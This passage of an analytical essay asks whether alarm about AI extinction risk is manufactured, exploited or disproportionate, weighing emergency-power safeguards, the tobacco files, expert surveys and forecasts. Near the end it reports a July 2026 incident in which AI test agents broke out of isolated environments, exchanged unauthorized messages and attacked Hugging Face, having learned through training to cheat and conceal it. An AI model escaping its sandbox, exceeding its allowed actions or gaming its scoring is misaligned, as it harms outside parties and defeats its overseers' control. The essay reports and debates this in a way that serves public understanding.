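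*An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (The Progressive, 2026) calls for legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system the moment a crisis begins. One statute could grant that power and limit it as Frazier suggests, so the two proposals are less opposed than they seem. They differ more over timing. The article also calls for bills to be ready to pass when "the political window opens", which probably means during a crisis, when Frazier thinks legislators are least careful.

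After Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency, one of Frazier's colleagues at the Cato Institute accepted that a real emergency could come, for example through a widespread cyberattack, and worried that people would be slower to believe it when it did.

### Do the safeguards work?

Frazier's expiry dates are sunset clauses, which end a power unless somebody renews it. They work badly if the holder of the power can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lasts one year but the president may extend it, according to The Fulcrum. Four national emergencies were in force in 1976, which appalled the senators in charge of reform. The Cato Institute counted 50 in early 2026. President Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office and extended it a year later without further explanation, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.

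The Cato Institute (2022) proposed that presidential declarations expire within about 20 days unless Congress approved them, and that Congress vote every year after that on whether to renew them. A majority loyal to the president could still renew a power indefinitely, but it would have to do so openly.

Sunset clauses are harder to apply to AI than to floods, because floods recede, while copies of a dangerous model may survive permanently. Legislators would then have to let the protection lapse while the danger remained, or keep renewing it until the vote became routine. Ordinary law suits a lasting danger better, but it may have no expiry date. New Humanist notes that the EU's AI Act provides for periodic reviews but has no hard sunset clause. Even when a power expires, the cameras and databases remain.

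Courts can strike down an abuse, but they often take months to do so. In October 2020 Michigan's supreme court ruled that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had prolonged the state's Covid emergency without the legislature's approval. By then she had issued nearly 200 orders. Days later the state health department reimposed mask rules and limits on gatherings under a different statute, one of about 30 that give Michigan officials emergency powers.

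The Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026) compares this with Trump's turn to other trade laws after the Supreme Court ended his emergency tariffs. The Mackinac Center helped bring the Michigan case, so it is hardly neutral, but it is right that a policy may survive when a court rules out one statute as its basis. Limits on emergency powers therefore have to cover every law an official might use.

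In the Yale Journal on Regulation, the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend emergency measures that pass a test in court. They intend the test for stable democracies with strong judges, other institutional checks and clear sunset clauses. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the test least useful when a leader is already dismantling those checks, which is the situation Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

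Narrow wording helps only if officials respect it. Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* describes how President Biden used the Covid emergency to invoke a law passed after the September 2001 attacks, which he claimed let him forgive student loans. The Mercatus Center, another free-market institute, argues that parts of his order on AI went beyond the defence-production law he based them on. A government can also pressure companies without using an emergency statute. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says that no specific law or set of rules limits when the American executive may penalise an AI company. Writing the law too narrowly is also risky, because the first real AI disaster may be one that nobody thought to list.

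Divided authority may be the most promising safeguard, since it doesn't rely on the good faith of a single official. In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks the United States will inevitably take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, and wants measures that distribute some of that power. Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that work only with the permission of several independent parties.

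Suppose three officials can authorise an emergency shutdown, and each decides independently. To use invented numbers, each has a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing when the emergency is real.

| Who must agree | Chance that an abuse succeeds | Chance that a justified shutdown happens |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
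| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring all three officials to agree gives the best protection against abuse but blocks more than a quarter of justified shutdowns. Requiring any two to agree prevents more abuse and blocks fewer justified shutdowns than relying on one official. These results depend on the officials being independent. If the president appoints all three, or they all take advice from the same AI system, they may make the same mistake, and the chance of abuse could rise back to 10 per cent.

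## What would show that a fear was manufactured

Limits on emergency powers make sense whoever started the alarm, but showing that somebody manufactured it requires evidence of what particular people knew and did. Critics rarely have private documents, so they infer this from circumstances, such as who profited or who paid whom. The American cigarette makers' private documents did become public, and they show the kind of evidence that would count as proof.

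### What the cigarette companies' files proved

Three weeks after the Plaza Hotel meeting that Kayser-Bril describes, the companies announced in newspapers across the country that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. In 1969 someone at the company wrote, "Doubt is our product." In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, swore before Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

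A former paralegal, Merrell Williams, had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, and newspapers began reporting their contents within weeks. Lawsuits by American states then forced the industry to release millions more pages. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, drew on them when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

The files were so damaging because they let critics compare, date by date, what senior people privately believed with what their companies said in public. Without the files, critics could show only that the companies profited from doubt, which would also have been true if that doubt had been honest.

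The cigarette makers denied a danger they knew about, whereas an AI company manufacturing fear would be proclaiming a danger its leaders did not believe in. The equivalent of Yeaman's memo would be a message in which an executive told colleagues that talk of extinction was nonsense but would keep competitors out.

### Who gained, and who knows whom

After Amodei's November essay, the conservative website Hot Air wrote that to understand what people do, "you first have to understand where their interests lie". It pointed out that Amodei wants regulation that would need outside auditors, many of whom have ties to Anthropic. The left-wing site Wonkette also pointed to a financial motive in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All, Say People Trying To Sell Us On AI* (2026), joking that people must treat such "madness" as legitimate as long as it makes "stock lines go up". Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War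 on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) argues that Sanders fell for a sales pitch.

Someone who benefits from a fear has a motive to create it, which is a reason to look further. The benefit doesn't show that they caused the fear, because too many people benefit. Newspapers gain readers and Sanders gains a cause, yet Townhall considers him a dupe. The benefit to companies is also uncertain. In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. On the same day, Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, although a fall in one morning's trading can have many causes.

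The argument from benefit is stronger when used to show exploitation, if a proposed rule serves the company better than it addresses the danger. Hot Air gives a possible example. Anthropic's draft legislation counted a model as "frontier" if its training took 10²⁵ calculations, while today's leading models take about 10²⁷. A threshold at 1 per cent of the frontier could burden much smaller companies, which Amodei says he does not intend. But the European Union had used the same number three years earlier, so someone may have copied it. The Dossier denies that there is a "secret conspiracy" and says the whole debate is public. A critic who alleges only exploitation can start from published proposals like this one and may not need leaked documents.

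Other critics point to financial and personal ties. RedState's *A Few Stray 'Terminators' Are Worth Blocking Leftists From an AI Information Monopoly* (2026) quotes a post that blames the Coxon story on a "tightly financially entangled regulatory capture cartel", nearly all of it funded by investors in Anthropic. Hot Air goes further, claiming without evidence that the auditors share houses and beds with people in Anthropic's circle.

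Shared funding can show that people are not independent. If five groups depend on one donor's grants, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to five. Shared funding also gives the groups the means to coordinate, but it does not show that they did so or that they disbelieve what they say. A donor who was terrified of AI would fund other frightened people and create the same network. The funding links do not support invention, but they support exploitation if the donors also stand to profit, and drift if like-minded auditors keep finding more to audit.

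### Dates and old jobs

Becker (2026), in *What Are the Odds?*, noted that Netflix had released a documentary about AI doom just as a "kill switch" bill for AI arrived in the Senate. According to his own headline, the film took three years to make, so work on it began long before anyone could have known when the bill would appear. Netflix could still have timed the release to coincide with the bill, but to show that, Becker would need evidence that someone there knew the senator's plans.

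Coincidences between AI documentaries and events in Congress are also common. Two documentaries about AI premiered at Sundance in January 2026, and in March the Associated Press' *Dueling documentaries illuminate the promise and perils of artificial intelligence* (2026) discussed one of them alongside a third. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress does something notable about AI in half of all weeks and that four documentaries appear at random times during the year. The chance that at least one appears in such a week is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. The films also have different messages. Emily Bender, who appears in both Sundance films, praises one and dismisses the other as hype in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026).

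Coxon's resignation prompted the same suspicion. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for regulation. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, asked how an unknown researcher's post could spread so fast with legislation already "waiting in the wings", and concluded that "None of this is an accident". Thorne was right about the timing, since Sanders and Casar had announced their bill five days before Coxon resigned. RedState reverses the order and describes Sanders as responding to Coxon.

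But two events can happen close together because a third caused both. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the field had been talking about it since. According to Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, Casar had already been won over by the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which prepared him to react.

Timing can show that people planned their publicity, as Coxon evidently did. Such planning is consistent with exploiting a fear, but showing that someone invented the fear would also require evidence that they knew the warning was groundless.

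The Foundation for Freedom Online bases its argument on people's past careers. It calls people such as Aviv Ovadya, who had proposed limits on Trump's Facebook posts, "regulatory migrants" from counter-disinformation. It also holds a fellowship at the German Marshall Fund against him, because the fund created Hamilton 68, a dashboard the foundation blames for getting ordinary Americans labelled as Russian bots. But the fellowship does not make Ovadya responsible for the dashboard.

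A person's career can show what they tend to recommend and how good their judgement has been. It most strongly suggests that they are exploiting a fear if they wanted a particular power first and discovered the danger later. Moving from social media policy to an AI company shows little by itself, because a company that wants advice on what chatbots should say will naturally hire people who have worked on what social media should allow.

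### Failed predictions, and theories that cannot fail

The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom* cites past forecasts of ice-free Arctics and drowned cities and says "the dates passed, but the demands did not recede". One of its examples is the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who published *The End of Nature* in 1989 and signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI.

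If a forecaster keeps getting the same subject wrong, people should trust the next forecast on it less. The missed dates in this case were about the climate, and McKibben's earlier cause is little reason to distrust the computer scientists who signed the same statement. Missed forecasts are relevant to whether the alarm is out of proportion, but they don't show dishonesty, since honest people also get things wrong. If officials keep asking for powers after their own deadlines have passed, that may also be evidence of exploitation or drift.

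In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument. He says American officials and experts have been predicting cyber catastrophe for thirty years, and that journalists treat the worry of serious people as evidence for the threat. He notes that in October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for a catastrophe, probably a cyberattack, expected within six to twelve months. That forecast at least has a deadline, so we will know by late 2027 whether it came true.

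Some warnings have no such test. Early in 2026, Citrini Research published a memo in which AI wrecks the economy by 2028. Its writers called it "a scenario, not a prediction". American shares fell by more than 1 per cent within a day of its release. The Business Times' *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is* argues that calling the memo a scenario let its writers make improbable claims without having to defend them.

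Some accusers leave less room for evidence against their theories. Mike Adams, writing for the website NaturalNews, makes the invention charge. He says that "there is no such thing as 'rogue AI'" and that governments, the media and Anthropic are pushing the story to create panic. He writes that any AI engineer who disagrees is "either selling something" or wants regulation that keeps competitors out. He also predicts that somebody will soon stage an AI cyberattack on banks or the power grid.

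An honest engineer and a lying one would both disagree with Adams, so the disagreement isn't evidence either way. It must also be possible for his prediction to fail. Suppose a reader gives his theory a 20 per cent chance of being true and puts the chance of a major AI attack next year at 50 per cent. If an attack would raise the theory's chance to 30 per cent, a year without one must lower it to 10 per cent, because the two possible updates have to average 20. But Adams sets no date, so he can always say that the attack is still to come.

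He also claims that every incident goes back to human instructions, and he counts fine-tuning as instruction. Since developers fine-tune practically every commercial model, no incident could count against his claim. The pseudonymous blogger aghostinthemachine, in *AI Psyop Incoming?*, calls the warnings "promises" and treats similar wording among experts as a sign that they are following a script, but people who have read the same reports also tend to use the same words. A critic can fairly ignore a denial, but treating it as proof does not support any version of the charge.

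### Why an interested witness counts for less

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A mechanic who needs the work can still be right that a car's brakes are worn out. Likewise, AI could still be dangerous even if greed motivated Amodei's warnings.

A driver is right to discount the advice of a mechanic who would recommend new brakes whatever their condition. His recommendation gives her no information about the brakes, so she should look at the pads rather than conclude that they are fine. Similarly, people can check an experiment in which a model deceives its testers, whoever paid for it, but they have to take an executive's private estimate of the risk of extinction largely on trust.

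Likelihood ratios make it possible to say how much to discount. Suppose an AI company calls for regulation, and a reader wonders whether it mainly seeks an advantage over competitors or is really worried. All the figures here are illustrative. Say that a worried company would make the call with 70 per cent probability and an advantage-seeking one with 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17, and the rule is:

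new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A reader who thought the two explanations equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1 and ends with 1.17 to 1, a 54 per cent chance that the company is worried. A sceptic who started at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, ends at 28 per cent. The call should barely change either reader's view, and people who quote it as proof of good faith or of a plot are mistaken.

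A private message in which an executive dismissed the danger would matter far more. Suppose an advantage-seeking company has a 10 per cent chance of leaking such a message, and a worried one only 0.1 per cent, perhaps because of a joke or a forgery. If a court forced the company to open all its files, the chance of finding the message might rise to 80 per cent for the first company and stay at 0.1 per cent for the second. The reader who had reached 54 per cent would then move as follows:

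| What people find | Probability if the company seeks advantage | Probability if it is worried | Chance that it is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks, with no such message | 90% | 99.9% | 56% |
| Leaks, with such a message | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| All the files, with no such message | 20% | 99.9% | 85% |

A lack of evidence that a fear was manufactured means little if hardly anyone has looked for it. A company can also be worried about a danger and want to gain from the response to it. Such a company might write privately that the danger was real and that the new rules would also hurt its competitors. That message would show that the company hadn't invented the fear, but it would support the claim that the company was exploiting it.

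### What would tell the two apart

The most useful observations are those that only one of the explanations makes likely:

| Evidence | Suggests advantage | Suggests worry |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Leaders tell colleagues that the danger is exaggerated | Leaders express the same fear when no customer or official can hear |
| Draft laws | The terms mainly burden smaller competitors | The terms cost the company itself the most |
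| Delays | The work was already late, and managers called it caution afterwards | Managers held back work that was ready |
| Staff warnings | Leaders repeat them in public and ignore them at work | Leaders change their plans because of them |
| Falling profits | The company stops warning when warnings become expensive | It continues |

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a fear was manufactured, as Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model shows. Hot Air quotes a critic who says the company missed its schedule and "rebrands the delay as heroic moral restraint". Planning documents from before the announcement could settle whether the company was already running late.

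### What has surfaced about AI

Nobody appears to have published an internal document, comparable to Yeaman's memo, in which an AI executive privately dismisses a danger that the company proclaims. The closest match in form concerns copyright. Mother Jones, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, quoted internal statements from the case in *AI exec* (2026). Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, wrote of perhaps "the largest theft of labor in human history", while the companies defend training on copyrighted work as lawful. The originals remain sealed, so readers have only the extracts that the publishers' lawyers chose. The extracts don't concern extinction, but they show that lawsuits can reveal damaging private opinions.

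Most of the private statements about safety that have become public express alarm. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. Alexander writes that Amodei, while at OpenAI, constantly told colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. That matches what he later said in public.

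The *New Yorker* investigation of Altman used hundreds of pages of internal documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments that he championed in public. That contradiction might mean that he does not believe the warnings, or equally that he believes them and wants to win. Many of the documents came from Ilya Sutskever and Amodei, who later left and founded competing companies. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes what the documents contain as alleged deceptions.

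These papers look more like the original tobacco case than its reverse, because they suggest that a company knew of dangers and did too little about them. But worried employees are more likely to leak evidence of danger than evidence that their bosses think there is none, so the leaks are a biased sample. A court or regulator could order a fuller search. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that the companies' safety statements could become evidence. The investigators may mostly be looking for companies that exaggerated how safe their products were, but the files they collect might also show whether anyone exaggerated the danger.

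## Whether the alarm is out of proportion

People can overreact to a danger even if nobody set out to frighten them. The alarm about AI plainly meets one of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic, concern, and partly meets three others, consensus, hostility and volatility. It is much harder to say whether it meets the fifth, disproportion, which a moral panic requires.

### Concern and consensus

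In October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely, and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would lose control of AI.

It is easy to tell a pollster about this fear, and it seems to change little in people's lives. In the same survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles describes a hypothetical reader who sees Evan Hubinger's warning that AI might kill everyone and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email.

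Most Americans also want AI regulated or slowed down. The figure was 83 per cent in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules, cited in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* People agree less about what the threat is. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which the British public's main worries were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service.

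### Two kinds of folk devil

Luccioni and LaCroix are right that a machine nobody has built makes an odd folk devil. Since September 2026, much of the anger has been directed at AI companies instead. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But the companies' executives have little in common with the teenagers in Cohen's study, because they are rich and powerful and some of them accept much of the charge.

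Opponents of the alarm have their own folk devil, the "doomer". In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls talk of extinction "nonsense with no basis in fact". He attributes it to a loss of faith in democratic government and competition for an audience. In *The Coming AI Patriot Act*, Adams predicts that people who ban AI models "will burn books and police thought next". This opposition could be a counter-panic, since it has villains and a forecast of disaster, and Adams gives no evidence that anyone who wants licences also wants to burn books. However, it lacks wide public agreement.

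### Bursts of news and slower opinion

News coverage of the danger has come in bursts. The open letters started one in the spring of 2023. The following January, headlines reported a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. In September 2026, the week Coxon resigned, anxiety about AI reached "new highs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

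Opinion has moved more slowly. In the Monmouth polls, the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the human race rose by 12 points in eight years. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, the median researcher has always put the risk of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent or more. A classic panic dies down as suddenly as it flares up, but alarm about AI has left the front pages and returned more strongly, while the underlying worry has stayed fairly steady.

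### Measuring alarm against an unknown danger

In a 1986 article, the British sociologist P. A. J. Waddington criticized how *Policing the Crisis*, by Hall and colleagues, judged disproportion. The book called the reaction to mugging excessive although robbery was still increasing, and Waddington objected that it did not explain how much alarm a given rise would justify. Without a neutral measure, he argued, "moral panic" was a polemical term that people used when they disapproved of a reaction.

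Nobody knows how large the danger from AI is, and there is no agreed measure of how much alarm a danger of a given size deserves. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of the standard ordinary people would use. It reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction from all causes at 5 per cent this century. People thought the chance would have to be about 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. By that standard, someone who put the risk from AI at 10 per cent could reasonably demand that it get much more attention, but not that it come before every other problem.

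Sheldon Ungar, a Canadian sociologist, argued in 2001 that the concept of moral panic fits poorly with newer fears about technology, such as those about nuclear reactors or chemicals. Scientists disagree about these hazards, so sociologists cannot easily show that anyone has exaggerated them. Officials often try to calm the public, and the blame tends to fall on companies and governments rather than on a marginal group. Much of this applies to AI, although some AI companies have joined in the alarm, which is unusual for manufacturers. Ungar's argument implies that a sociologist may be unable to say whether a fear is justified.

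Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that predictions of extinction cannot be tested. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The same standard applies to anyone who calls the alarm excessive, because they cannot know that people are exaggerating the danger unless it can be estimated at least roughly.

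### How the verdict depends on the probability

One way to estimate the risk is to look at past events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI in some way. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found that the estimate depends heavily on which events one chooses and how one combines them. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

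Suppose that delaying advanced AI would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but would cost a million lives because new medicines would arrive later. Both numbers are invented. With 8.3 billion people alive, the lives saved on average are:

chance of extinction × 0.1 × 8.3 billion

| Chance of extinction | Lives the delay saves on average | Lives it costs | Is the delay worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
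| 1 in 10,000 | 83,000 | 1 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830,000 | 1 million | No, narrowly |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3 million | 1 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | 83 million | 1 million | Yes |
| 1 in 6 | 138 million | 1 million | Yes |

The answer changes when the risk is about 1 in 830, or 0.12 per cent, which is well within Freitas Groff's range. It also depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk. If the delay cut the risk by only one part in a thousand, it would be worth a million lives only if the risk were above 12 per cent. People who agree about the size of the danger can therefore still disagree about whether a response to it is excessive.

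As Loi and colleagues warn, a calculation like this goes wrong if the stakes are so large that they outweigh everything else. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. The table avoids the problem by counting only people now alive. Someone who counted all future generations would find the delay worthwhile at a far lower probability, but would need to be much surer that the probability wasn't even lower.

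### What AI researchers think

Nobody knows the true probability, so both sides turn to experts. Alexander used AI Impacts' survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* to show worry outside the companies. Katja Grace and her colleagues conducted the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. They asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

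*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes a survey by AI Impacts. The group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median risk estimate was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a risk of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

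The median had doubled from 5 per cent in the 2023 survey to 10 per cent. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. The figure covers both extinction and "disempowerment", which includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

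Scientific American reported several criticisms of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions adopted a "doomer" perspective, and some told respondents to assume that somebody would build a machine better than people at every task. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because nobody had explained how extinction would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement concerned about AI. Grace replied that the question about extinction should not be the only one researchers answer, but that at least one survey should ask it.

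The low response rate in the 2024 survey leaves room for a large error. If every researcher who did not reply put the risk below 10 per cent, only about 5 per cent of those invited would put it at 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent of those who responded. But AI Impacts gives good reasons to reject that extreme assumption. Its invitation to the 2023 survey did not mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines gave the same median as everyone else, so activists probably didn't produce the result. The matching medians also support Dietterich's suspicion that most respondents did not analyse the question carefully.

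In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most, and 3,718 answered. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, while about 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87 per cent thought the benefits were at least as great. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who began the survey. The 4,260 people in their final sample were about 4 per cent of those invited, compared with 8 per cent for AI Impacts in 2024.

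The two surveys are more consistent than the headlines suggest. Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but few put it first. In AI Impacts' own survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Researchers also disagreed about what to do. When asked in late 2024 which pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace. By November 2026, more than half of researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may have shifted, but the newer question was about frontier development and the earlier one was about AI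 in general.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that over half of the AI researchers they surveyed in 2023 blamed public concern about AI largely or almost entirely on misunderstanding. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5 or 10 per cent might well say this about people who think extinction is likely. The public would then be overstating the probability, but a risk of 5 or 10 per cent would still be an enormous danger.

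### Why the estimates differ so much

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was about 3 per cent. The median among superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, was about 0.4 per cent.

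Superforecasters' good record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd has long argued that human-level AI may be near, so he has a stake in this result. The finding somewhat weakens the case for the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk, but a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

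AI researchers have no track record of predicting human-level AI either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can have one, and that experts change their answers when the wording changes. In the 2024 survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098.

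Who is asked matters at least as much. At a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate of the probability was around 50 per cent. Some of the disagreement among specialists may come from what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Those who know the arguments may worry more because the arguments are good, or they may have read them because they were already worried.

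*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models, when asked AI Impacts' question, gave an average answer of about 10 per cent. The models learned from text in which people had been giving that figure for years, so their answers add little independent evidence. Geoffrey Hinton described the state of knowledge fairly in September 2026, when he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10 per cent seemed not unreasonable.

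Estimates of lesser disasters can be just as misleading. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. But the definition of catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause. The estimates also apply to each risk separately, though NDTV reported the whole study as "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would range from 10 per cent, if they always happened together, to 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), if they were independent.

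### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in environments that were supposed to be isolated. According to METR's independent investigation, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

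The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

This looked like an early example to people who fear losing control of AI. Breakthrough Journal sees no sign that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the models had learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. Human hackers had used some of the agents' techniques for decades.

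This account is probably right about much of the cause, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI doesn't need a will of its own either. It covers the world with smiling faces because it learned the wrong lesson from training. Breakthrough Journal calls misalignment incoherent because people apply the term both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an order not to hack. The term may well be too broad, but the agents still broke their instructions and attacked another company.

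The article's stronger objection is that people have drawn conclusions far beyond the evidence. It compares the tests to test flights that push a prototype to its limits, and argues that every high-profile incident so far has happened in conditions designed to test a model. Even Hubinger says the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. But Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of any test. The attack on it is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its systems for days, but much weaker evidence that such systems could kill everyone.

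An AI that could hack a company would still face many practical obstacles to killing every human being. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one mistake ruins it. Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so an AI that killed us would destroy what keeps it running unless machines already did all that work. They expect the long transition to a fully automated economy to provide "checkpoints" at which people could see the danger and intervene.

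Swoboda and colleagues treat this argument as one of the three most popular against existential risk. It gives a good reason to doubt the shortest timetables, but it assumes that people will notice a checkpoint when they reach one. In July 2026 OpenAI did not notice one for a week, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

Breakthrough Journal favors discussing catastrophe rather than extinction. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, so someone who wrongly predicts extinction could still be right to be very alarmed.

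### Earlier false alarms

Critics say OpenAI has raised false alarms before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Some researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

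Fears about GPT-2 were exaggerated because it was too weak to do much harm. But OpenAI had warned about fake text, not extinction, and called the staged release an experiment. Later models made convincing fakes easy to produce, and by 2024 false information was the risk that most concerned the researchers in AI Impacts' survey. OpenAI's warning came too early, and as a result the public waited nine months for one model.

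The psychologist Amy Orben described a recurring cycle in "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics" (2020). In her account, a new technology spreads, the public and politicians become anxious, and scientists start studying it almost from scratch. Before they have reliable answers, a newer technology arrives and they begin again. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Adults later had similar worries about television, video games and social media.

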